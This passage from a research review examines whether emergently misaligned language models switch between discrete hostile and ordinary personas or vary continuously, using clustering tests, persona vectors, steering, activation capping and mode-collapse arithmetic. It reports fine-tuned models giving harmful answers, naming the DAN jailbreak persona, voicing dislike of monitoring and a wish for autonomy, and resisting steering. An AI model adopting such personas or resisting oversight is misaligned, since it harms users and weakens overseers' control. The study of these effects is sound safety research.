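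The bound on $w$ assumes that the persona is present before the model receives the question. But in a new conversation, the persona can emerge only after the model has the question, so its share could differ from one question to the next. A defender of the two-persona reading could then fit any set of rates by choosing a separate share for each question.

A better test is whether bad answers cluster within conversations. If a researcher lets a conversation develop for a few turns and then asks two unrelated questions, $i$ and $j$, in separate branches, the two-persona model predicts

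$$P(\text{both bad}) = w\,b_i b_j = \frac{r_i r_j}{w}.$$

If the answers were independent, both would be bad with probability $r_i r_j$, so the hostile persona multiplies that probability by $1/w$. With $w = 20\%$ and a 6% rate of bad answers on each question, both answers are bad in 1.8% of conversations instead of 0.36%. A few hundred conversations would usually be enough to detect this difference.

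A continuous trait would also cause clustering, but a third question can distinguish it from two personas. With two personas, all three answers are bad $1/w^2$ times as often as independence predicts, which is the square of the ratio for pairs. If hostility instead varies by degree and raises the rate of bad answers on each question in proportion, the ratio for triples is larger than that square. For example, a trait spread evenly between zero and some maximum gives a ratio of 1.33 for pairs and 2 for triples, while two personas with the same ratio for pairs would give 1.78 for triples. Three answers are enough here, instead of the usual four, because the ordinary persona's rate of bad answers is fixed at zero.

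### Whether bad answers cluster

No published study seems to have measured this clustering in emergently misaligned models. The standard evaluation asks each question in a new conversation, so it shows how often each question gets a bad answer but not how often two bad answers occur in the same conversation.

The closest measurement comes from ordinary models. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes an experiment that extends conversations by three exchanges with a simulated user. When a model's first reply violated a requirement, its replies at the second, third and fourth turns violated it again in 69.1%, 67.4% and 67.5% of cases. A lasting persona would produce a steady rate like this, but so would differences in subject between the benchmark's conversations, if each conversation keeps returning to its own subject.

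The first violation also stays in the prefix, where it can make later ones more likely. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), harmful answers in the prompt made some models broadly misaligned without any fine-tuning, but this depended on the prompt presenting them as behaviour to continue rather than evidence to consult. A model's own previous replies are a natural example of behaviour to continue. Unless the replies are sampled in separate branches, clustered violations would therefore be weak evidence of a persona.

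### Reasoning that names another character

The most direct evidence in the outputs comes from models that write out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding some copies for insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. The original model often mentions in its reasoning that it is answering as ChatGPT. Some of the copies rewarded for bad answers named a different persona, such as "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" or a "bad boy persona". They also mentioned DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character users invented to get ChatGPT to ignore its rules.

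To count these mentions, Wang and colleagues had a judge model check each piece of reasoning for references to a persona other than ChatGPT. Models rewarded for wrong advice made such references on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. However, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, describes them as occasional.

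If a model reasons as ChatGPT in one run and as DAN in another, its outputs come close to a written record of two characters taking turns. But the difference in counts between models doesn't show that the misaligned answers come mainly from the runs that name a character. Even if they do, the name might only describe a direction the reasoning had already taken. A researcher could check by replacing the name with "ChatGPT", leaving the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and sampling the answer a hundred times. If the answers are just as bad as before, the name made no difference.

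### One villain or several

If fine-tuning always brought out the same hostile persona, the resulting models should describe themselves in similar ways. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked 150 times which one it resembled more. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer.

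| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent personas because their self-descriptions match their behavior. They call the other three inverted personas. The difference appeared again when each model had to pick its own answer from a pair. The financial-advice model correctly identified 99% of its very harmful answers. The insecure-code model identified only 14% of its very harmful answers, but 97% of its harmless ones. The inverted models did rate themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model on a separate scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), scoring between 0.28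 and 0.41 compared with 0.04.

These results fit poorly with a model that switches between an ordinary persona and an openly hostile one. If a hostile persona that admits to being misaligned appeared in even 5% of the insecure-code model's conversations, the chance of never seeing it in 150 trials would be about 1 in 2,000. The share derived from Betley's GPT-4o was at least 20%. Training a model to hide flaws in code could instead have taught it a deceptive character, which would naturally claim to be aligned. But a persona account that allows hostile characters to be either honest or deceptive about themselves predicts little about self-descriptions. Asking the model to choose between two descriptions can also turn a moderate leaning into a nearly unanimous answer, so it may hide variation between runs.

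The harmful behaviour was less consistent. Every model gave harmful answers to more questions over ten runs than in a single run. The insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the 350 questions over ten runs. A 10% chance of harm per run would produce that figure if every question carried the same risk, but the average chance must be higher if some questions are riskier than others. Either a hostile persona that appears in some runs or a fixed chance of harm on each run would explain the inconsistency.

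The kinds of harm differ between models too. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items from the domain of the training data. Control models fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same training prompts showed almost no misalignment, so the prompts alone did not cause the effect.

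If a single hostile persona appeared more often in some models than in others, all eight rates would rise in the same proportion, by the formula $r_q = w\,b_q$. Models with the same overall rate would then have the same profile, but Domingues and colleagues found widely different profiles. Wang and colleagues had seen a simpler version of this pattern, in which models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. A single hostile persona shared by all the models therefore can't explain the results, though each dataset might bring out a different one.

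### More extreme and less repeatable ratings

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play characters in general. They assigned 100 personas to models from four families and had each persona rate 30 questionnaire items about morality from 0 to 5, ten times per item. They compared each original model with one copy fine-tuned on secure code and another on insecure code.

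The insecure copies gave more extreme ratings. For GPT-4o, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% in the original to 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The contrast was clearer on a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, where 30% of ratings were at the ends of the scale in the original, 27% after secure code and 60% after insecure code. The models could still follow instructions. When GPT-4o had to look up a number in a table and return it in the same format, all three versions gave 300 correct answers out of 300.

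The ratings also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente's consistency measure, the inverse of the typical spread between repeated ratings, fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself. Ratings that changed usually changed by one point after secure code, but often by more after insecure code. For GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least four points in 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and item, compared with two after secure code and none in the original model.

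Those 109 cases are the closest this literature comes to a missing middle. Costa and Vicente sampled at temperature 0.1, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the tenth power. If a 5 is twice as likely as a 0 at temperature 1, it is 1,024 times as likely at temperature 0.1. A model that gives both a 0 and a 5 in ten tries must assign them almost equal probability at temperature 1, with no rating between them much more likely than either. The distribution for such an item either has a peak at each end or is nearly flat.

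Still, the 109 cases make up only 3.6% of the combinations, and each rating is a single choice with no later answers to compare it with, so nobody knows whether a run that gives one extreme rating would answer other items like a different character. The model may also use the ends of the scale because of how it converts an opinion into a number, much as a judge's scale can create false groups. A single, stable villain might hold extreme opinions, but it should hold the same ones each time, and repeatability here was low.

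### How robust the effect is

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. About 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and another round of bad advice did not bring it back, which looked like a permanent return to the ordinary persona. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

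Length therefore explained much of the apparent recovery, but not the original misalignment. Rao and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but earlier demonstrations may exaggerate how robust it is. They also saw no strong signal on StrongReject, a test of whether models help with harmful requests. This is a little surprising if the model has become a generally malicious character, because such a character would presumably help with a crime.

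Misalignment can also depend on the system prompt. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example during training. This reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment in standard tests, where the instruction was absent. But the misalignment returned when a system prompt mentioned insecure code, for example by telling the model that it writes such code. The same prompts did not affect the original model or one fine-tuned on secure code. As with the secret pirate instruction, the difference in output comes from the prefix.

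### Explanations without a persona

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a "toxic persona" may be a high-level description of a simpler change, in which fine-tuning partly undoes safety training and raises the probability of harmful tokens that were already possible before that training. If so, the questions on which the base model did badly should also be among the worst after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged about 0.3. The original models' activations while processing a question, before any harmful fine-tuning, also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores, which leaves at least half unexplained.

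Tim Wyse and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2025, that fine-tuning makes a model more responsive to cues in the prompt and more likely to see hostile intent in a harmless question. Such a model might respond to a request for quick money as if the user wanted to commit a crime. This would explain why misalignment varies so much between questions and system prompts. Unlike the persona account, it implies that bad answers to unrelated questions in separate branches shouldn't cluster if the model misreads each question separately. They might still cluster if the model forms a lasting impression of the user.

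Nadaf describes a third possibility, in which the changes from training that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The broad change in behaviour would then be a side effect of how the model stores what it learns, and the model would not need to infer anything about anyone's character.

Defenders of the persona account reply that these explanations leave too much to coincidence. Wang and colleagues argue, much as in the persona selection model, that strengthening a bad character makes the bad training answers more likely and also brings out the character's other habits. The result of the educational-code control fits this explanation well where it replicates. Defenders also have evidence from inside models. Wang and colleagues and Nadaf could both cause or suppress broad misalignment by changing activations linked to bad characters, and so could Vetter, Kaczér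 and colleagues (2026) in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*.

Attempts to train good character give mixed support to the idea that training selects a whole persona. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Earlier that year, Anthropic reported that documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour in very different situations, but that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough. If every kind of fine-tuning selected a whole character, demonstrations should have carried over more easily.

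### Which premises the evidence supports

The best-supported of the five premises in the argument for switching is that the varied answers come from the model. Repeated runs of one prompt produce both harmful and harmless answers, and Domingues and colleagues' controls make it unlikely that the test questions alone explain the variation. The exact rates of harmful answers are less certain, because they can change with the judge and the cut-off. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so the share of answers scoring below 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

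It is less clear whether the answers form separate groups. A few very different answers, such as a plan to rob a bank and a suggestion to find freelance work, don't show that answers in between are rare. The studies mostly report averages or the share of answers past a cut-off, and neither would show whether few answers fall between the groups.

Comparing models before and after fine-tuning gives good evidence of a common cause, since training on one narrow dataset changes answers on many subjects. As with the archaic bird names, this doesn't show that a single model switches between personas, because fine-tuning could equally have made every conversation slightly more dangerous.

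Persistence remains untested in emergently misaligned models, since the steady rates in *EUDAIMONIA* come from ordinary ones.

The evidence is weakest on whether intermediate states are rare or unstable. Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the training data and found mild misalignment at 25% wrong health advice and at 75% insecure code. A mildly misaligned model could show a fully hostile persona occasionally or be slightly hostile all the time. Asking unrelated questions in separate branches from many saved openings would tell the two apart.

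## Inside the model: traits as directions or personas as separate regions

Asking unrelated questions in separate branches takes thousands of replies, and each reply is only a rough sign of the state behind it. With an open model, a researcher can also look at that state through the activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. If some combination of activations tracks hostility, the researcher can record the value of that combination in many conversations and see whether intermediate values are rare. The researcher can also change the activations and see how the text changes.

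### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in the activations that tracks and controls a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues published the standard method for finding one in 2025, and *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adapts it. The researcher writes pairs of instructions, one telling the model to show a trait such as flattery and the other telling it to avoid the trait. The model answers 40 questions several times under each instruction, and a judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100. Some studies discard unclear cases. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair of answers only if one scores at least 50 for the trait and the other less than 50. The researcher averages the activations $h$ over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind, and subtracts:

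$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

To steer the model, the researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the activations of one layer at every token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) does this for 53 traits, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Chen's team found vectors for seven traits in two small models, including evil, flattery and making things up. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the vectors for those three predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused.

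Subtracting one group's average from another's produces a vector whether or not there is a gap between the groups. Height is continuous, for example, but subtracting the average measurements of the hundred shortest people in a town from those of the hundred tallest still gives a direction. The paired instructions themselves create the two groups, much as assigned levels of ADHD traits did in *Stable Personas*.

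Smooth steering doesn't rule out separate modes either, because the average hostility score could rise steadily as a growing share of answers became fully hostile. Researchers would have to plot the individual scores at each steering strength to check for this.

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, argue that a single direction misses part of a persona. They train a classifier to detect from the activations whether the prompt contains a persona instruction, remove the direction it relies on, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than chance. They then scale the activations along the removed directions by a factor from −2 to 2. Reversing the activations along these directions significantly weakened five of six personas in Llama 3 8B. But their "personas" include using emoji and writing in capital letters,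 so a behaviour that researchers can strengthen or weaken by changing activations isn't necessarily a character.

### The toxic-persona feature and similar findings

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment without choosing a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They measured how much fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad data raised each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts. Then they steered the original model with each of 1,000 features whose activity had risen strongly, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

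They named the top feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

The other nine features are evidence against a single evil persona. Several relate to sarcasm, and their effects differ. The toxic-persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Vetter and colleagues found similar variety in open models. Given the same prompt, one feature in Gemma 2 9B produced megalomania, another produced rigid views on gender, and a third produced calls for mass mobilization. Randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misalignment, so these effects aren't just a result of disturbing the model.

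In Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed training data, the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the measured rate of misalignment was still zero. This pattern could come from a continuous internal change that affects the text only past some threshold, or from a hostile mode that appears too rarely for the test to catch.

Nadaf showed that a related structure exists before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the wording of the answers was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects and summarized each subject's differences with four directions. These sets of directions overlapped 657 times as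 much as random sets would.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to the original model caused misalignment that increased with the amount added. This supports the view that fine-tuning draws on a character the model could already represent. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad task, which may be why broad misalignment didn't appear. The increase in misalignment with the amount added is as ambiguous as other steering results.

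### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues mapped 275 roles. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. They averaged the model's activations over the answers that were sufficiently in character, which gave one point per role. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Four components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

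The first component, which measures likeness to the Assistant, was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The Assistant lay close to one end of this component but near the middle of the next nine. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the ordinary Assistant minus the average over the roles. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations described earlier, the models moved away from the Assistant along this axis.

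Steering a model a little way from the Assistant made it more willing to claim a human life or another name. Steering it further made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. To prevent such changes, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum $\tau$ for the model's position on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of activation $h$ along it. If $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 to bring it to 5. It leaves a position of 8 unchanged. Capping activations at several neighboring layers cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss of performance on standard tests. This shows that position on the axis affects behavior, but capping would work equally well whether positions vary continuously along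 the axis or have a gap between them.

### What principal components leave out

Finding only a few principal components does not show that a model has only a few personas. Principal component analysis uses only variances and covariances, so it cannot distinguish separate groups from a continuum any more than correlations can.

Suppose half of a model's conversations lie near −10 on some internal scale and half near +10, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. The overall variance is 100 + 1 = 101. A single normal distribution with the same variance peaks at zero, where the two groups leave a gap. If a second, unrelated scale has a variance of 9 in both the two-group and single-group cases, the first principal component explains 101/110, or 92%, of the variance in each. A histogram of positions along that component would show the difference.

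Testing whether personas are separate regions requires a histogram of many separate conversations from one prompt. A histogram of Lu and colleagues' roles would not be enough, because each point is an average, and a role whose answers split into two kinds would appear as one point between them. The positions of the points also depend on the list of roles, which the researchers developed with Claude. An empty stretch between "consultant" and "ghost" may only mean that nobody listed a role in between.

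*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) studied about 2,000 personas in three models with seven to eight billion parameters, and estimated that the personas lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. Professional roles such as doctors and teachers form dense clusters, while fictional characters are isolated, and these differences in geometry remained in comparisons between areas of similar density. Distance along the surface was a better predictor of which personas would behave alike than straight-line distance.

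They also steered models from one persona to another in ten steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, for pairs where the surface curves most, following the curve moved personality scores in the right direction 69% of the time, compared with 52% for a straight path, which is about chance. A researcher who tried only straight paths might take the poor intermediate personas as evidence of a gap, when the path had left the surface. The better results along the curve suggest that many characters have usable intermediates, but don't show that a model would stay at one after steering stopped.

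Clusters can also come from the method that displays them. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports distinct clusters in the activity of "persona neurons" for four topics. Its plot uses linear discriminant analysis, which uses the topic labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. Some clusters still overlapped, which the paper interprets as a sign of a continuous space.

### The case for separate regions

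Beckmann and Butlin propose that the space of personas contains a few regions with natural boundaries. They call a region "privileged" if the model tends to enter it and "sticky" if it is hard to move the model out of it. Physicists call such a region a basin of attraction. To count as a persona rather than a quirk, the region must also affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. If such regions exist, a model could have behavioural modes even though every activation is a point in a continuous space.

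*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can contain basins of any kind. The researchers took activations from real text, drew circles through them in activation space, and passed the points on each circle through several layers. The layers moved neighboring points closer together in some places, which shrinks small disturbances, and spread them apart in others. Real activations lay where points moved together, and a barrier where points spread apart usually separated two of them. Artificial activations with the same means and covariances as the real ones usually shared a single basin.

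Finlayson and colleagues found two basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct along the direction that controls refusal, one for refusals and one for compliant answers. Pushing a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

A defender of separate personas can build on this. Layers may pull activations into basins, and Beckmann and Butlin's editing experiment suggests that the model draws on stored activations from its own earlier words. If both are true, each new sentence could return the conversation to the same basin, and hostile text in the prefix would strengthen the effect. The whole process could then have two stable states, even though neither was selected before the first word.

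Finlayson and colleagues' basins describe what happens to one token as it passes through the layers, but a persona has to last over hundreds of tokens, so the basins don't establish that personas are separate regions. There were also barriers between randomly chosen web-text tokens, so a model must have far more basins than anyone would count as personas.

### Three candidate regions

Beckmann and Butlin are most confident about the assistant region. Post-training concentrates the model's behaviour there, and they argue that the model leaves only under pressure from the conversation. But a model without separate regions could also stay where it is until the conversation pushes it away. If the assistant is a separate region, the model should return to it after a small push, and the evidence doesn't include a test of this.

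Their main example is a conversation in which a user gradually persuades Qwen 3 32B to speak as a conscious being. They write that its position "drifts steadily away from the assistant pole". If the model were in a sticky region with a boundary, its position should move little at first and then change rapidly. Lu and colleagues, who generated the conversation, conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant's region. The user's latest message also strongly influences a model's position, which leaves less for a pull from the region itself to explain.

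Fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on dangerous advice about extreme sports change models in highly correlated directions. Beckmann and Butlin interpret this as convergence on one region, an "evil" persona. But models can move in the same direction by different amounts, so they may not end up in the same region, and a continuous trait of malice would also produce a shared direction. Beckmann and Butlin also cite a finding that a model is hard to steer back once a conversation has made it evil. This could be because the persona tends to persist, or because the hostile text is still in the prefix and affects later output.

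A better argument for separate personas is that playing a role differs from becoming a character. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model more deeply induced to be Voldemort does not. Prompted historical roles leave a model's internal representation of what is true largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changes it more broadly. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that roles are shallow and sit on top of a few deeper personas. To show that the deeper personas are discrete, researchers would have to deepen the induction gradually and find that refusals and judgments of truth change together at one point.

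The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "Aura" to the apparently conscious beings that some users believe they have discovered in a chatbot. Capping activations along the Assistant Axis makes this persona's behaviour disappear. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious. The model also began to express a dislike of monitoring and a desire for autonomy, which is good evidence that these traits have a common cause. The evidence is weaker for Beckmann and Butlin's claim that a model needs active pressure to leave the persona's region, since their own small edit of stored activations was enough to bring back the Assistant's description of itself.

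### Sudden changes under smooth control

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) show how a quantity that changes smoothly can produce abrupt changes in behaviour, which might otherwise seem to favor separate regions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts containing up to 128 sample exchanges, all answered as a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist would answer. They then asked the model new yes-or-no questions, with and without steering toward that persona.

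In their model, examples and steering both add to the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona. If $p$ is the probability of such an answer, $N$ the number of examples and $m$ the steering strength, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $b$ is the starting level, $a$ the effect of steering and $\gamma$ the effect of examples. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before. (This $\alpha$ is not the steering strength from the earlier formula.) The probability passes 50% when the right side reaches zero, which happens at

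$$N^* = \left[-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, then $N^*$ is $6^2 = 36$ examples without steering and $4^2 = 16$ with a steering strength of 1.

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 98% | 99.8% |

With 16 examples, increasing the steering strength from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 12% to 88%. If $a$ were 10, a strength of 0.4 would have the same effect, and someone who tried only whole-number strengths would see a jump from 12% to nearly 100%. The log-odds would still increase continuously with steering strength. The change in probability looks sudden because of the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probability.

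The formula predicted the model's average behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98, but the pattern broke down under very strong steering. A mixture of two characters with changing weights would give these averages, and so would a continuous trait that passes through an S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues describe the result as a change in the model's belief in one persona over its alternative, which sounds like the mixture.

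The same arithmetic could explain why an evil persona is hard to reverse. In the unsteered column, the log-odds reach 4 after 100 examples. If a few friendly messages then lowered them by 1, the evidence already in the prompt would keep the probability of an answer that fits the persona at 95%.

### Pushing a model to the middle and letting go

A better test for a gap is to put a model halfway between two supposed personas, remove whatever is holding it there, and see where it goes. It would have five steps:

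1. Record the model's internal position in many ordinary conversations of each kind, and find the midpoint.
2. Use examples or steering to bring new conversations to the midpoint, and have the model write several paragraphs there.
3. Stop the steering, save the text, and continue it in 100 branches on neutral subjects.
4. Record the position after every sentence, then ask unrelated questions in separate branches.
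5. Repeat from starting points on both sides of the middle.

To see what might happen, let $x$ be the position, with the Assistant at −1 and the hostile persona at 1. If both are basins, each sentence might change the position by the rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,(x_t - x_t^3),$$

which moves any starting point except zero toward −1 or 1. If only the Assistant is a basin, each sentence might instead take the model 30% of the way back to −1. If there are no basins, the model would on average stay where it is. The table shows the position after seven sentences.

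| Structure | Released at −0.1 | Released at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two basins | −0.97 | 0.97 |
| Only the Assistant is a basin | −0.93 | −0.91 |
| No basins | −0.10 | 0.10 |

If there are two basins, a small difference at release becomes a large one. Real conversations also vary at random, so some branches released at 0.1 would end on the Assistant's side, but few would stay in the middle.

If the text written during the second step is short and happens to end on a hostile sentence, that sentence could tip the rest toward hostility, as an early draw tips the urn toward one color. A longer, evenly mixed passage reduces this risk. If an urn starts with 100 balls of each color and gains ten at every draw, it ends up between 30% and 70% red more than nine times in ten. A model with two basins should still move away from an even mix after a long mixed passage.

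Steering can also push activations to places that ordinary text never reaches. If the activations then move to one side, the model may only be correcting an unnatural state. To check for this, the researcher should reach the midpoint with text alone in some runs and compare the results.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close to the first half of this test. Some of its five models occasionally stopped partway through a steered answer and explicitly started again. Suppressing internal features linked to self-correction reduced these restarts by 25%. This is evidence of resistance to steering, but the study counts only recoveries stated in the output, so it misses the gradual returns that would help most in distinguishing a basin from a deliberate correction.

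### Drift in long coding sessions

The regions would also have to matter in ordinary use, where conversations can last for hours. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs. They saved each session at several points and asked the model questions in separate branches. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the usual assistant. For comparison, the same model also answered after meaningless filler text of equal length.

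A model that says it has no favorite programming language in a fresh chat might readily choose Python after a long session. Ding and colleagues gave 23 models one real session of 9,643 agent steps, and 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after it than after the filler. In September 2026 tests of newer models, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6.

Across the full set of sessions, the change was already present at the first measured point and then declined slightly. It persisted after compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to save space. This pattern fits a switch to a second persona, but it also fits a model matching the style of technical work, which continues throughout a session. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, which suggests that style matching may be the explanation.

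Among the models tested throughout the long session, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, 0.83 points. This figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers form two groups. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because across the full set of sessions the average gap was positive when scored by some judge models but not by others.

A reminder and example totalling about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to their usual style. This seems to be only weak evidence against a separate region that the model tends to stay in, because the reminder included the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which almost determines its answer to a question about its favorite language. A neutral change of subject would be a fairer test. Ding and colleagues say they measure style, not a hidden persona, and steering along the one internal axis they tried did not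 reproduce the change in scores.

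## Mode collapse: what a narrow range of outputs hides

Tests for a second persona need answers that differ, but many chatbots give almost the same answer every time. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may produce the same one each time, that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. "Mode" here is the statistical term for a peak, not a mode of behaviour.

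A collapsed model can have more than one persona, because collapse reduces the variety of answers to a single prompt, while a persona is a pattern across many prompts. For example, a model could answer every cooking question with the same friendly sentence and every legal question with the same insult. Each prompt would get only one answer, but the answers would suggest two characters. Varied answers don't require several personas either, since one cheerful character could tell a hundred different jokes. Collapse can also hide a persona that the model could write but now almost never does.

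### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the ratings that developers use in post-training. Raters compare answers, and the developers train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. If raters do too, they will favor answers that the base model already found likely. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and write the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

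$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the base model and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels out.)

Training raises the average reward but charges a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is to multiply each answer's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale. The bias contributes a factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, so the trained model has

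$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If many answers are equally useful, as with jokes, only the power $\gamma$ matters. Any bias makes $\gamma$ greater than one, which makes likely answers even more likely.

To test for a bias toward typical answers, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that human raters judged equally correct. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability about 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

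This is good evidence that preferences and typicality go together, but typical answers may also be clearer or better organized, which a rating for correctness wouldn't capture. In one of the four collections, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people. The size of $\gamma$ is also uncertain, because the estimates of $\alpha$, 0.57 and 0.65, are for the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens and a $\beta$ of 0.1, an estimate of 0.57 would imply a $\gamma$ of only about 1.06.

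### How sharpening changes the shares

Suppose a base model gives one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%. Raising these probabilities to the power of 4 makes the shares proportional to $0.6^4 = 0.1296$ and $0.4^4 = 0.0256$, or about 83.5% and 16.5%. The minority answer still appears, but less than half as often as before.

Raising probabilities to a power can also change which persona is more common, because one persona can appear in many wordings and the power applies to each wording separately. Suppose persona A has 60% of the base model's probability, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and persona B has 40%, spread evenly over four. Each of A's wordings then has a probability of 0.6%, and each of B's has 10%. At a power of 2, A's total is proportional to $100 \times 0.006^2 = 0.0036$ and B's to $4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.04$, so B's share of the answers rises from 40%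 to about 92%.

In general, a persona with share $w$ and $n$ equally likely wordings ends up, after sharpening, with a share proportional to $w^\gamma / n^{\gamma-1}$. Sharpening therefore favors personas with fewer wordings. Refusals would gain for the same reason, because they use stock phrases. The shares a researcher observes in a chatbot differ from those in the base model, and the personas may even rank in a different order.

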